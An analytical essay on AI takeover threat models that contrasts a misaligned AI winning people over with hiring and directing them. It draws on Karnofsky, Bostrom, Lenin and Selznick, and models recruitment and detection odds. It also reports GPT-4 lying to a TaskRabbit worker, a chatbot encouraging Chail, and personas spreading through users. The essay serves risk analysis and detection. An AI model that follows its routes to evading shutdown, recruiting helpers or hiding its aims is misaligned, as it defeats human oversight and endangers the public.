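# Signs that would tell coordination-led from persuasion-led power seeking by a misaligned AI

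## Why a misaligned AI would need people

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers fear that a capable misaligned AI would seek power, meaning money, access, computing power, allies or authority beyond what its assigned task needs. It would depend on people for much of this, because software has no body and cannot legally own property such as a building. It could try to change people's beliefs or loyalties, or it could hire, pay and direct them without changing their opinions. A bid for power is persuasion-led if it depends on winning people over, and coordination-led if it depends on organising their work. These labels are not standard in the field.

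Misalignment can arise because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing down its goals line by line, and they have limited means of checking what it ended up aiming at. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worries in an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, that companies are building powerful, easily copied systems without much insight into whether the systems have goals, or what those goals would be. (He discloses in the same interview that he is married to the president of Anthropic, a leading AI developer.) Misalignment differs from misuse, in which an AI system obeys a person who directs it to do harm. It also differs from a plain fault. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, treats misalignment and "pure malfunctions" as separate ways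 people could lose control of an advanced system.

A chatbot answers questions and leaves its user to act, whereas an AI agent uses tools to take actions itself, such as browsing, messaging or paying, with little human supervision. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of replying to a colleague's email. A chatbot can help draft the reply, but an agent can in theory receive the email, work out what its user might want to say and send the answer.

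Developers and outside testers use capability evaluations to find out in advance what a model could do with such tools if it tried. Propensity is how often the model attempts the behaviour, and it can be high or low whatever the model's skill: an excellent forger might almost never forge. Apollo Research judged in November 2025 that capability testing was not yet mature enough to base a whole system of governance on. It recommended more attention to the setting in which a model works, the tools it can use and the permissions it holds. It also warned that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more tools and permissions. That would already be power seeking through a person, even if the person only clicked "allow".

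### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky set out the case for human allies in his 2022 Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He leaves aside whether AI systems would turn on humanity and considers what would happen if a great many of them did so together. By defeat he means that AI systems literally kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Karnofsky assumes an AI that can do everything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but nothing more. Other writers had concentrated on superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any human, which might invent overwhelming weapons or talk people into anything. Karnofsky summarises that case, but his own argument doesn't rely on it.

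Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Karnofsky, using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computation again to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies would number over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

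The inputs are rough. Karnofsky calls Cotra's report a bounding exercise and not a literal prediction, and the running cost he uses is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Still, if the count were ten times too high, there would be tens of millions of skilled workers, and their number would grow. Copies can earn money from skilled work and use it to rent hardware for more copies. They can also research how to run copies more cheaply. Karnofsky thinks the population could reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he offered this version of the argument to anyone who doubts that being "smarter than human" would matter much. He said the whole case for concern can be made assuming AI never becomes smarter than a person, because AI systems, unlike people, can multiply by copying.

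Every copy of the AI runs on a server that somebody owns and can switch off. If it became obvious that the AI systems were hostile, humans could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers stand. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AI systems. To avoid being shut down, they would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property they control where they can run servers and factories without interruption. It need not be large, since a huge population of AI systems could fit into a small space, perhaps underground.

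Human allies could supply a headquarters. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems give these people valuable intellectual property, or instructions for making a lot of money, and ask them to rent servers and acquire property of their own. The headquarters would then officially belong to humans, and he expects that the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect and respond to. This approach also works in a world that has kept human-level AI scarce. A single system might break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people and start making money, until its allies were running huge numbers of AI systems. To outsiders, this might look like a group of people renting servers to trade with mathematical models.

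Karnofsky allows that there are ways other than finding allies. AI systems might exploit security holes in a company's machines and fake useful work while using the servers for something else. They might pose as a customer and rent server time, since cloud providers don't generally require anyone to appear in person. They could also make a deal with a government, though that is another way of getting people to help. The options that avoid people look fragile, because the company that owns the machines could discover the faked work by looking closely, and someone could expose the invented customer by asking for identity documents. A building also needs an owner, a tenant and someone to let in the electrician. This argument rests on reasoning about the scenario rather than measurement, and it would weaken as robots took over more physical work.

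A bigger assumption is that the AI systems act together. Some object that rival companies and governments would each have their own AI, so no single force could defeat all the others. Karnofsky replies that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. That reply works only if most AI systems share an aim or can make deals with one another that leave humans worse off. Otherwise, a misaligned system can draw on fewer copies and has other AI systems looking for it, so human help becomes more valuable to it.

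Karnofsky guesses that there would be some warning signs, but doubts that they would be enough for anyone to notice in time. He compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to succeed together. Until the AI systems saw such a chance, they would mostly behave themselves.

### Means of recruitment

Karnofsky names four ways in which AI systems could recruit people: manipulation, deception, threats such as blackmail, and sincere promises. His example of a promise is that the AI systems will probably end up in charge somehow and will then treat their helpers better. He does not sort these methods into persuasion and coordination, and they do not divide neatly between the two.

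Manipulation, which influences people by bypassing or impairing their reasoning, mostly belongs with persuasion. A threat can work without changing anyone's convictions, as when a blackmailed executive signs the papers while loathing the blackmailer. Deception can serve either route. An AI might deceive people into thinking its cause is just, or it might deceive them only about who the client is, so that someone rents a warehouse for what they think is a logistics firm. A sincere promise resembles pay, except that the pay comes later and only if the AI wins, so the recruit has to believe an extraordinary claim, that the AI could win, before the offer is worth anything.

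Wages are not among the four, but the allies in the scenario are effectively paid, because they receive intellectual property and instructions for making money.

### Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier drawn up a list that keeps these abilities apart, in his book *Superintelligence*. He calls them superpowers and means the word strictly: an ability counts only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can muster. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book, has the six as follows:

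- intelligence amplification, with which an AI improves its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for gaining support and getting out of human control
- hacking, for stealing money and machines, and also for escape
- technology research, which could yield weapons, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, which brings in money to spend on the takeover

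Manipulating people, making money and planning are separate skills, and Bostrom allows that AI systems might differ widely in which they have. One could be rich and well organised but bad at persuasion, and it would do better to hire people than to try to persuade them. This gap might not last, because an AI can use some skills to build others. In the guide's example, an AI with strong AI research skills might build social skills for itself, so a weak result on a persuasion test is less reassuring for such a model.

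The list omits the ability to run an organisation, which means dividing up a job, finding people to do the parts, paying them and checking their work. One would have to combine strategizing and economic productivity, with a little social skill for interviewing people, to get it. A participant in the guide's online discussion came close to the idea when considering an AI that could only trade. The participant remarked that the AI would grow by investing money in hired labour rather than through its own work.

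In a review that the guide quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis challenged an assumption behind the whole list, that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants are more intelligent than mice but do not control them. The objection is weaker against Karnofsky's argument, because the AI systems he describes are no cleverer than their opponents and get their power from numbers, money and helpers.

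### Agents in late 2026, and who would notice

Consumer agents already have some of the tools Karnofsky's scenario calls for. OpenAI's Dots, which reached $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between chats, although the user still approves every purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Muse, a rival agent from Meta, can fill out forms and negotiate for its user. It can also take on larger jobs, such as setting up a new business, according to Ortutay.

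Ordinary use of these products therefore involves spending money and arranging what other people do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes examples such as helping to rearrange volunteers' shifts at an event and looking for leads for a growing side business. Some agents also hire people. An observer who sees an agent send a dozen messages about Saturday's shifts learns almost nothing about its aims.

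The route an AI took would largely determine who had a chance of noticing. Persuasion leaves traces in the developer's chat logs, in posts and accounts on online platforms, and in the memories of the people the AI tried to persuade, who may never mention it to anyone. Hiring and buying leave contracts, job adverts, invoices and payment records with banks, card networks, cloud providers and freelance marketplaces.

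A purchase by a Dot is an easy case. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user confirms the items and the total with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed, and the payment network issues a token that stands in for the real card. Some businesses keep agents out altogether. United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets.

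A human ally of the kind Karnofsky describes would remove most of this evidence. If the ally rents servers with their own card for a real trading business, they look like an ordinary customer to both the bank and the cloud provider. The conversation in which the AI recruited them might survive in the developer's logs, provided the AI was running on the developer's machines and not as a copy elsewhere. Even then, the developer may never learn about the server rental, and the bank has no access to the conversation.

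## What makes a bid for power persuasion-led or coordination-led

We can sort most plans by removing one ingredient at a time and asking whether the rest of the plan would still work. A persuasion-led plan would fail if nobody's convictions changed, while a coordination-led plan would fail if nobody assigned, paid for and combined other people's labour. Some plans need both ingredients and some need neither.

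| Works if no convictions change? | Works if nobody organises people's labour? | Kind of plan | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Persuasion-led | Voters and officials come to believe that switching the AI off would be wrong |
| Yes | No | Coordination-led | Paid contractors set up servers for a client they know little about |
| No | No | Both | A political movement wins new members and gives them orders |
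| Yes | Yes | Neither | The AI steals money by hacking, or blackmails one official |

In the first question, "convictions" means only what people want, whom they are loyal to and who they think should hold power. It doesn't include the beliefs anyone forms when they take a job, such as that the client exists and will pay. If those counted, every plan involving people would be persuasion-led.

The thought experiment also has to assume that the AI sticks to its plan. A capable AI that failed to persuade people would probably try hiring them instead. If the test allowed the AI to change its plan like this, almost any part of almost any plan would seem unnecessary.

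### Four cases

Suppose an AI runs a firm. It finds customers, hires staff and spends the profits on servers it controls. This plan is coordination-led because it needs staff to sign the lease and install the machines, but it doesn't depend on what they or the customers think about AI. The test would give the same answers for an honest firm with an AI manager. It sorts bids for power by what they depend on, but it can't show whether a particular business is a bid for power.

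A bid for power by an AI preacher with a large audience and no organisation is persuasion-led. Followers send money and protest whenever the developer proposes to retire the model, but each of them acts alone, so the plan depends entirely on their devotion. Once the preacher appoints local leaders and relies on them to do particular jobs, the plan also depends on coordinating their work.

Blackmailing an official for a password is coercion, which fits neither description. It doesn't change the official's convictions, and one person handing over a password isn't an organised workforce. If the AI blackmailed thirty people and gave each of them part of a single project, the plan would look much more like the firm, except that people would work out of fear rather than for wages.

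A disciplined party that uses propaganda is harder to classify. It seems to need both persuasion and coordination, because its members believe in a cause, take orders and try to win others over. But it may be able to use far more people than it converts. The Bolsheviks, who took power in Russia in 1917, are the usual example.

### How a small party can control larger bodies

Lenin set out his views on organisation in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), when Russian socialists were working illegally and hiding from the tsar's police. He wanted a small core of professional revolutionaries to handle everything secret, such as drafting leaflets and appointing local leaders. Trade unions, reading circles and other groups would surround this core and be as loose and open as possible. He argued that the police would find a smaller core harder to uncover, and that more people could then safely join the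 movement around it.

Lenin attacked a rival plan for workers' groups with elected committees, membership dues and monthly accounts. He wrote that its records would be "a very paradise for the police". Polish socialists had tried extensive benefit funds of this sort and soon dropped them because they led to so many arrests.

Lenin also wanted to divide the work into very small tasks, so that more people could do them and the police would find it harder to build a serious case from an arrest for something petty. He hoped for helpers in the post office, the railways, the customs service and even the police, most of whom would stay in their ordinary jobs and never join the secret core. One factory inspector was already passing on information, but complained that he didn't know whether it reached anyone.

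These helpers cared about the cause, and Lenin thought that people would never do the small jobs unless they were convinced the work was necessary and important. But he was writing about volunteers who risked prison. An AI with money could pay people to do work that looked harmless, and they wouldn't need to be convinced of its importance.

A plan can rely on people's convictions without having to change them. Lenin wrote that Russia was producing more and more discontented people who were ready to help, and that the party lacked organisers who could use them, so he did not see a shortage of believers as the main problem. If an AI found people who already wanted something that suited it, and gave them jobs to do, its plan would be coordination-led even though every recruit was sincere.

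The American sociologist Philip Selznick later studied how communist parties gained influence over organisations much bigger than themselves. His book *The Organizational Weapon* came out in 1952. According to Blumer's *Review of The Organizational Weapon*, published the same year, Selznick held that communists aimed less at indoctrinating the masses than at capturing unions, veterans' organisations, youth groups and other useful bodies. They did so with what he called a "combat party", a trained and disciplined elite. The work had four parts:

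- getting access to the target group
- neutralising rivals who were also trying to control it
- making the positions they won look legitimate, so that people accepted their authority
- mobilising the captured group for the party's purposes

This multiplies a party's strength. Suppose thirty party members join a union with ten thousand members and twenty officials. They turn up to every meeting, campaign hard for higher wages, vote together and discredit the officials who stand in their way. Several of them win posts, which give them a say over the union's money, its newspaper and its decisions to strike. Most of the ten thousand joined to get better pay, and that is still their aim. They follow the new officials because members normally follow officials.

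In this example, the thirty need strong convictions but the ten thousand need no new ones, so whether the plan as a whole is persuasion-led depends on how the thirty came to take part. The party needed persuasion as well as organisation if it had to convert them, but organisation was enough if they already believed or if someone paid them.

Selznick's account has weaknesses as evidence. Blumer admired the book but thought it paid too little attention to the many cases where these tactics failed, so it gives little idea of how often a small group succeeds. Harris (1952), in *Old Fables in New Jargon*, a hostile review in a Marxist journal, objected that no party like the one Selznick describes existed before Stalin remade the communist parties. Lenin's own party had factions and open criticism. Harris also thought Selznick gave organisation too much independent weight, since social conditions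 and politics determine what kinds of party arise.

Persuasion also contributed to the Bolsheviks' success in 1917. Bliese (1969), in a study of Lenin's ideas on persuasion, considers this certain. The case shows that a small organisation can direct much larger ones, at least in a country where many people are discontented.

### The case for persuasion

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues in detail that a misaligned AI would start by trying to shape public opinion. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person, and the cocoon is a layer of human support that protects the AI while it is still weak.

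The argument applies to an AI that can influence beliefs on a large scale but can't safely seize infrastructure. The AI needs so much computing power that it can run only in a few large data centres, where people could shut it down. If it tried to build a physical base, such as a drone factory, people would notice and stop it before it could defend the base.

A misaligned AI might try to win over the few people who run its data centre. But unless it won over all the important ones at nearly the same time, the organisation could split. Even if it succeeded, a legislature, an angry public or a foreign government could intervene. The AI would therefore try to make shutdown unwelcome to as many people as possible, and seek physical power only later.

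The author expects the AI to take small steps, each chosen to gain some support without provoking much of a reaction, rather than attempt anything like mass hypnosis. It would offer different people different reasons to go along. Some followers would treat it with religious awe. Others would see the religious language as a metaphor for a profitable partnership between people and AI. The most worldly would conclude that the AI was going to win anyway and that they had better join it. The company running the AI might tolerate this because devoted users are good for business.

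The author acknowledges that the scenario assumes the AI stays at this middling level of ability for a long time and that one AI is well ahead of the others. If many groups could build an AI capable of taking over, and there were quicker ways than mass persuasion, at least one of those systems would probably try a quicker way. The author scored how far conditions in late 2025 favoured the threat, and gave the assumption that one AI is well ahead only two out of ten.

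Another difficulty is that mass opinion tends to move slowly and in public, and a message meant for millions will also reach journalists and opponents. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another LessWrong essay, reports a friend's argument that a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next, whereas a society notices that something odd is happening and pushes back. The essay disagrees, but concedes that religions find it very hard to win converts and have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest or adoption.

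The *Memetic Cocoon* essay argues that people are quick to notice open threats and much slower to notice a gradual change in ideas. That may be true, but gradual persuasion takes time, and the developer may replace or restrict the AI in the meantime. The essay mentions that OpenAI took steps to limit users' exposure to GPT-4o even though some users had become attached to it, so commercial interest did not completely protect that model.

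An AI could back several ambitious people instead of addressing the whole public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes a "portfolio of human proxies", in which the AI helps many would-be leaders and then concentrates on those who make progress. Even if political success is mostly luck, an AI that backs enough candidates needs only one of them to be lucky. Lenin failed for years before war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could wait too. Backing many candidates doesn't make the process quick, and *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that a superintelligent AI would have far faster ways to gain power.

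### The case for hiring and directing people

Paid work avoids the slowest part of persuasion, which is winning people over to a goal, because people routinely take jobs from strangers whose goals they don't share. An AI that needs a warehouse needs only one person willing to rent it, even if the public hasn't accepted the idea of AI systems owning warehouses. Karnofsky's argument that AI systems could acquire property through human allies relies on small arrangements of this kind, which most people need never hear about.

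Directing people can also make them more effective than they would be alone. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagines five slightly above-average people with different skills who all trust one another through a shared AI, and thinks they would be formidable. For example, the same person rarely has both the technical skill to work out how a social media algorithm operates and the social skill to exploit it, but an AI could introduce two people who each have one of those skills. The people in that comment are emotionally attached to the AI, so the plan also needs persuasion, though five well-paid freelancers might do some of the same work without that attachment.

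People who are paid to help an AI are less loyal, however, than people it has persuaded. They can leave for a better offer, and may go to the police if they discover what the work is for. Paying workers also does little to prevent a public decision to shut the AI down. If a legislature is about to vote on a ban, changing legislators' minds would help the AI more than having a hundred reliable contractors.

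The better route therefore depends on the obstacle the AI faces. If it has money but lacks servers, premises or someone to sign a contract, hiring people looks easier. If the obstacle is a decision that many people share, persuasion looks more useful. A small early bid for power seems more likely to be coordination-led, because it needs only a few people and no visible change in public opinion. This judgement rests on argument alone, and nobody has observed enough such bids to check it.

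### Every ally can give the plan away

Recruiting anyone risks exposure. An ally may have second thoughts, boast to a friend, or get arrested for something else and offer the police information about the plan.

The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of people who know the plan. If each person has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, the chance that it stays secret among *n* people is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is about 82 percent for ten people, 36 percent for fifty and 13 percent for a hundred. The 2 percent figure is invented, and real risks are not independent, since one informer can lead investigators to everybody they have met. Lenin kept his core small partly because of this problem.

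Workers who know nothing of the plan have less to give away. If each of them had only a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it, two hundred of them would be about as risky as the ten confidants. An AI that can hire people without explaining the plan could therefore involve many more people at the same risk. Somebody still has to understand how the pieces fit together. The AI can do that itself, whereas a human leading a large plot usually has to trust a few deputies.

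A popular movement has a different secret to keep, which is what the AI eventually intends. Most followers need never learn this, and they can talk about the movement freely because it grows through publicity. In the *Memetic Cocoon* scenario, the risk of exposure comes from the worldly followers, who understand the message best and could explain it to everyone else. Exposure would badly hurt such a movement if its members felt deceived. A contractor who learned the same thing might not feel betrayed but could still fear prosecution.

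### Copies in place of staff

An AI that can copy itself may not need many human allies. If the copies share its aim, they won't quit or go to the press. They could do the programming, planning and bookkeeping, and manage any people still involved.

The research organisation Forethought makes a version of this argument about human plotters in *AI-Enabled Coups (2025)*. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check on power. Advanced AI could remove this check if leaders replaced their staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. A military leader who would once have had to talk soldiers into a coup could order AI-controlled robots to carry it out. Only part of the army would need to be automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters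 could keep other forces from intervening.

Forethought describes AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, including systems that can control robots as capable as human soldiers. Most of its routes to a military coup also require the armed forces to have already deployed such systems. The exception is a group that secretly builds its own force. The report is mainly about humans who seize power with AI systems that obey them, though Forethought allows that the AI might turn out to be misaligned. The coup could then succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power from the people who had used them.

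A misaligned AI acting on its own behalf could use copies of itself for office work long before it could replace the people it needs for physical and legal help. Robots might eventually do the physical work, but the AI would still need people for the legal help. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 once manufacturers mass-produce them.

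As long as the AI still needs some human help, copies of it make a coordination-led plan easier. They can do the management that would otherwise require trusted deputies, and the AI can hire fewer people and tell them less. Once copies and robots could do everything, the answer to both questions in the test would be yes. The AI would still be seeking power, but it would no longer need to persuade or coordinate people.

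### Plans that change route

A plan can move from one row of the table to another as it progresses. The *Memetic Cocoon* plan starts as persuasion-led, but when the AI later goes after physical power, it might use hired workers, machines or loyal followers organised into a workforce. A participant in the discussion of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests a shorter sequence for an AI that is very persuasive but can't yet run an economy without people. It would convince everyone that researchers had solved AI alignment, encourage them to deploy robots faster, and take over once the robots could do the work, at which point it would no longer need persuasion.

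Coordination can also come before persuasion. An AI might run a quiet business for several years, with staff who have no interest in the AI's aims, and then spend the profits on a political campaign. The combat party Selznick described organised itself before it tried to make its authority acceptable to a wider group.

The answers to the two questions depend on whether they are asked about one stage or the whole plan. Earning the money in the quiet business is coordination-led. If the campaign is indispensable, the whole plan also needs persuasion, but there may be no campaign to observe during the business years. An investigator who classified the business correctly would know what the AI depended on at the time, but could still be wrong about what it would need next.

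## Persuading recruits one at a time

One could argue that every coordination-led plan is a persuasion-led plan in small pieces. An AI cannot coordinate anybody until it has recruits, and recruiting people means giving them a reason to act, which is persuasion. On this argument, an AI that hires twenty contractors has persuaded twenty people, one after another.

### Whether hiring is a kind of persuasion

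An AI that seeks power through coordination still needs recruits, at least until its copies and robots can do all the work. But it may have to persuade far fewer people than it uses, because a courier will deliver its parcels and a clerk will file its company's papers as they would for any other customer.

Recruits also need a reason to act, but the AI doesn't always have to supply it. Freelancers on sites such as Fiverr and Upwork already want work when a client contacts them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal study of AI agents that hire people, describes RentAHuman, a site where agents advertise jobs for humans. One advertised job was to meet a man named David at the door of Soho House in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

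Giving someone a reason to act is not necessarily persuasion. The wage gave whoever took the Pepsi job a reason to turn up without changing what they thought of David or of AI. By contrast, a successful argument for AI rights changes what the listener wants, and the listener may act on it for years without hearing from the AI again.

A job offered under a false description is harder to classify. Suppose an AI tells a contractor that the servers in a rented garage will process holiday photos. The contractor agrees because of this false belief and might otherwise refuse. The plan is still coordination-led, because the belief is only about the job and doesn't make the contractor want to defend the AI if its developer tries to switch it off. The AI doesn't need the contractor's support as long as the contractor stays ignorant of the real purpose.

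Both routes do use some of the same skills. Krook points out that AI agents can persuade, deceive and manipulate as chatbots can, and can also offer payment. An AI that is good at talking to people will find it easier to hire them and to convert them, so skill at persuasion is some warning of both routes. Experiments that measure shifts in opinion only partly test this, because agreeing with an argument is different from agreeing to do a task, such as renting a garage.

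### Four kinds of recruit

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay mentions "unwitting, or allied" humans who might help AI systems manufacture robots with hidden means of control. That leaves out people who know what they are doing and do it for the money, and it puts mild supporters together with fanatics. A fuller list has four kinds:

- Paid and unwitting recruits do a job without knowing what it is for.
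- Paid and knowing recruits understand the purpose and take the money anyway.
- Sympathisers help because the request suits something they already care about.
- Committed believers put the AI, or its cause, ahead of their own interests.

Two questions separate them.

| Recruit | Do they stop when pay stops? | Do they stop when they learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid and unwitting | Yes | Usually |
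| Paid and knowing | Yes | No, because they know it already |
| Sympathiser | No | Often, if the AI's aims conflict with theirs |
| Committed believer | No | Often not |

These answers follow from the definitions, and real people's answers will be less clear-cut. "The truth" also has several parts. A contractor may not mind that the client is an AI, may become uneasy on hearing that the AI's developer knows nothing about the job, and may quit only on learning that the servers are part of a bid for power.

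Unwitting workers also have a legal reason to quit once they learn the truth. Krook expects their liability to depend on what they knew, under the principle that an "innocent agent" who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime is not guilty of it. They lose that protection if they carry on. Recruits who knew from the start never had it, which makes them reluctant to go to the police, but they could sell what they know if the AI stops paying them.

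Sympathisers can do a lot of work for an AI without pay. Someone who campaigns for AI rights might gladly publicise an AI's complaints about its treatment, but be horrified to learn that it planned to disempower people. The AI would have to hide its aims from such sympathisers, much as it would from an unwitting contractor.

Believers may explain the truth away, and the AI can help them do it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes a user who was discussing AI sentience with a chatbot and brought it contrary articles and accounts from acquaintances, which the chatbot dismissed. A general warning may not fully solve the problem either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that tells people what they want to hear.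 Warning the simulated user about sycophancy made severe false beliefs less common but did not eliminate them. Restricting the chatbot to factual statements did not eliminate them either. Real users could do better or worse.

Paid recruits fit a coordination-led plan, and so do sympathisers who already agreed with the AI when it found them. Believers are evidence of persuasion only if the AI convinced them, so an outsider would need to know what they thought before they met it. Recruits' motives can also change. A freelancer who spends a year working for a friendly and generous client may start doing favours for nothing.

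An observer who sees only the work can't tell the four apart. Four people could each rent a garage on the same terms, and the difference would show only when a bank froze the AI's account or a journalist published the story.

### Fewer approaches and longer conversations

The number of people an AI must approach is the number of helpers it needs divided by the share who accept. If it needs 20 helpers and 1 percent of people say yes, it has to approach 2,000 people. If it becomes persuasive enough for 10 percent to say yes, it has to approach only 200.

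Better persuasion probably takes longer conversations, because the AI has to learn about each person and answer their doubts. The table uses two more invented assumptions: a crude approach takes two messages and a skilful one takes thirty, and each person approached has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting the approach, independently of the others.

| | 1 percent accept | 10 percent accept |
|---|---|---|
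| People approached | 2,000 | 200 |
| People who refuse | 1,980 | 180 |
| Messages in all | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Chance that at least one person reports it | 98 percent | 33 percent |

The better persuader writes more text but leaves far fewer strangers who might report it. That advantage could shrink because people who have had a long conversation have more reason to be suspicious and more evidence to show. If the chance of a report rose to 1 in 100 per long conversation, the chance of at least one report among 200 people would be 87 percent.

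A messaging service or freelance marketplace would be best placed to notice the 2,000 short approaches, because one account, or several similar ones, would be sending much the same message to strangers and getting few replies. The 200 long conversations look more like ordinary friendship or business. The developer might notice them if the AI runs on the developer's servers and the developer reviews the logs. Otherwise, the recruits' friends and families are most likely to notice, since they may see that someone has a new interest or a new source of money. In both cases, a bank sees about 20 people receiving payments, or none if the helpers are unpaid.

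The calculation is different if the AI advertises a job, because applicants come to it, or if it runs inside a popular chatbot, where users start the conversations. With a million users, it would need only 0.002 percent of them to help to get its 20 recruits. But if it raised the subject with all of them, the requests would be in the developer's logs.

Between 2021 and 2026, four cases became public in which people acted for an AI system or with its encouragement. None is known to have been a bid for power.

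### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC) test whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. One task was to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

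The worker was paid, and was deceived only about who the client was. The worker added a laughing reaction when asking whether the client was a robot, and might have solved the puzzle even if told the truth, but it's impossible to know.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers provided the TaskRabbit login and explicitly suggested hiring a worker, and that only the lie about eyesight was GPT-4's own choice. People sometimes retell the story as though the model had thought up the whole scheme. The same account treats the episode as proof of skill at social manipulation, which is a lot to conclude from one excuse given to someone who presumably wanted to finish a small job.

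The episode also provides little evidence about GPT-4's own goals. ARC had set the goal, and lying to achieve an assigned goal is different from seeking power for oneself. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own, but it had not given the model extra training for the task or tested the version that OpenAI later released. By 2026 the lie would often be unnecessary, since people who answer adverts on RentAHuman know that the client may be an AI agent.

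### Chail and the chatbot Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. He had been talking to a companion he called Sarai on Replika, an app for creating artificial friends and partners. Krook relates that when Chail told Sarai he was an assassin, it replied "I'm impressed", and when he described his purpose, it called that "very wise".

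The dates bear on whether this was recruitment. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), Chail formed his plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He applied for police and military jobs that spring, partly to get closer to the royal family, and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December, so Sarai could not have given him the idea. Chail also told a psychiatrist that the figures he regarded as angels, including Sarai, had encouraged him but never told him to do it.

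The encouragement may still have mattered. One psychiatrist thought that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to it. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought the app's supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Krook writes that the judge, Hilliard, found the chatbot's words to be part of the reason for the crime, but in the sentencing remarks this is the psychiatrists' opinion. Hilliard himself gave weight to Chail's belief that he would be reunited with Sarai after death.

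Chail was not working for money, and learning part of the truth about Sarai did not stop him. On 18 December he asked Sarai how much of its love was a lie, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it said their love was real. Hilliard thought Chail sometimes tested his beliefs against reality but did not accept the results. Hilliard also found that Chail was psychotic by the time of the offence, so Chail's reaction is a poor guide to how most people would respond.

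Sarai's replies don't follow a consistent plan. Earlier in December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live, and he later told police that remembering this made him give himself up. A chatbot that went along with whatever its user seemed to need at that moment would produce both kinds of reply. Nothing in the case suggests that the chatbot would have gained anything from the Queen's death.

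The case also shows how little you can tell from the length of a conversation. Chail and Sarai exchanged more than 5,000 messages on a companion app in a little over three weeks before his arrest, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. That is more than the crude recruiter in the example above would send to 2,000 people.

### Personas that spread through their users

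In 2025 some chatbot users began posting on behalf of personas that they believed had "awakened" in their conversations. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes the pattern, based on a manual search through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts. Reports rose sharply in early April, and most involved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

The users posted "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which store enough about one persona for it to reappear elsewhere. They also set up websites and forums, campaigned for AI rights, and published long manifestos, many of them written explicitly to get into the training data of later models. Lopez tried a few of the seeds and found that about half worked.

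These users come closest to committed believers. Nobody paid them, and moderators who removed their posts did little to discourage them. Yet Lopez reports that some recovered, most often after "a lie too blatant". They had noticed the lie themselves, which may be more convincing than an outsider's warning. Many others drifted back to their old interests after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that August. They may have been acting partly in return for the persona's company, and their efforts faded when it ended.

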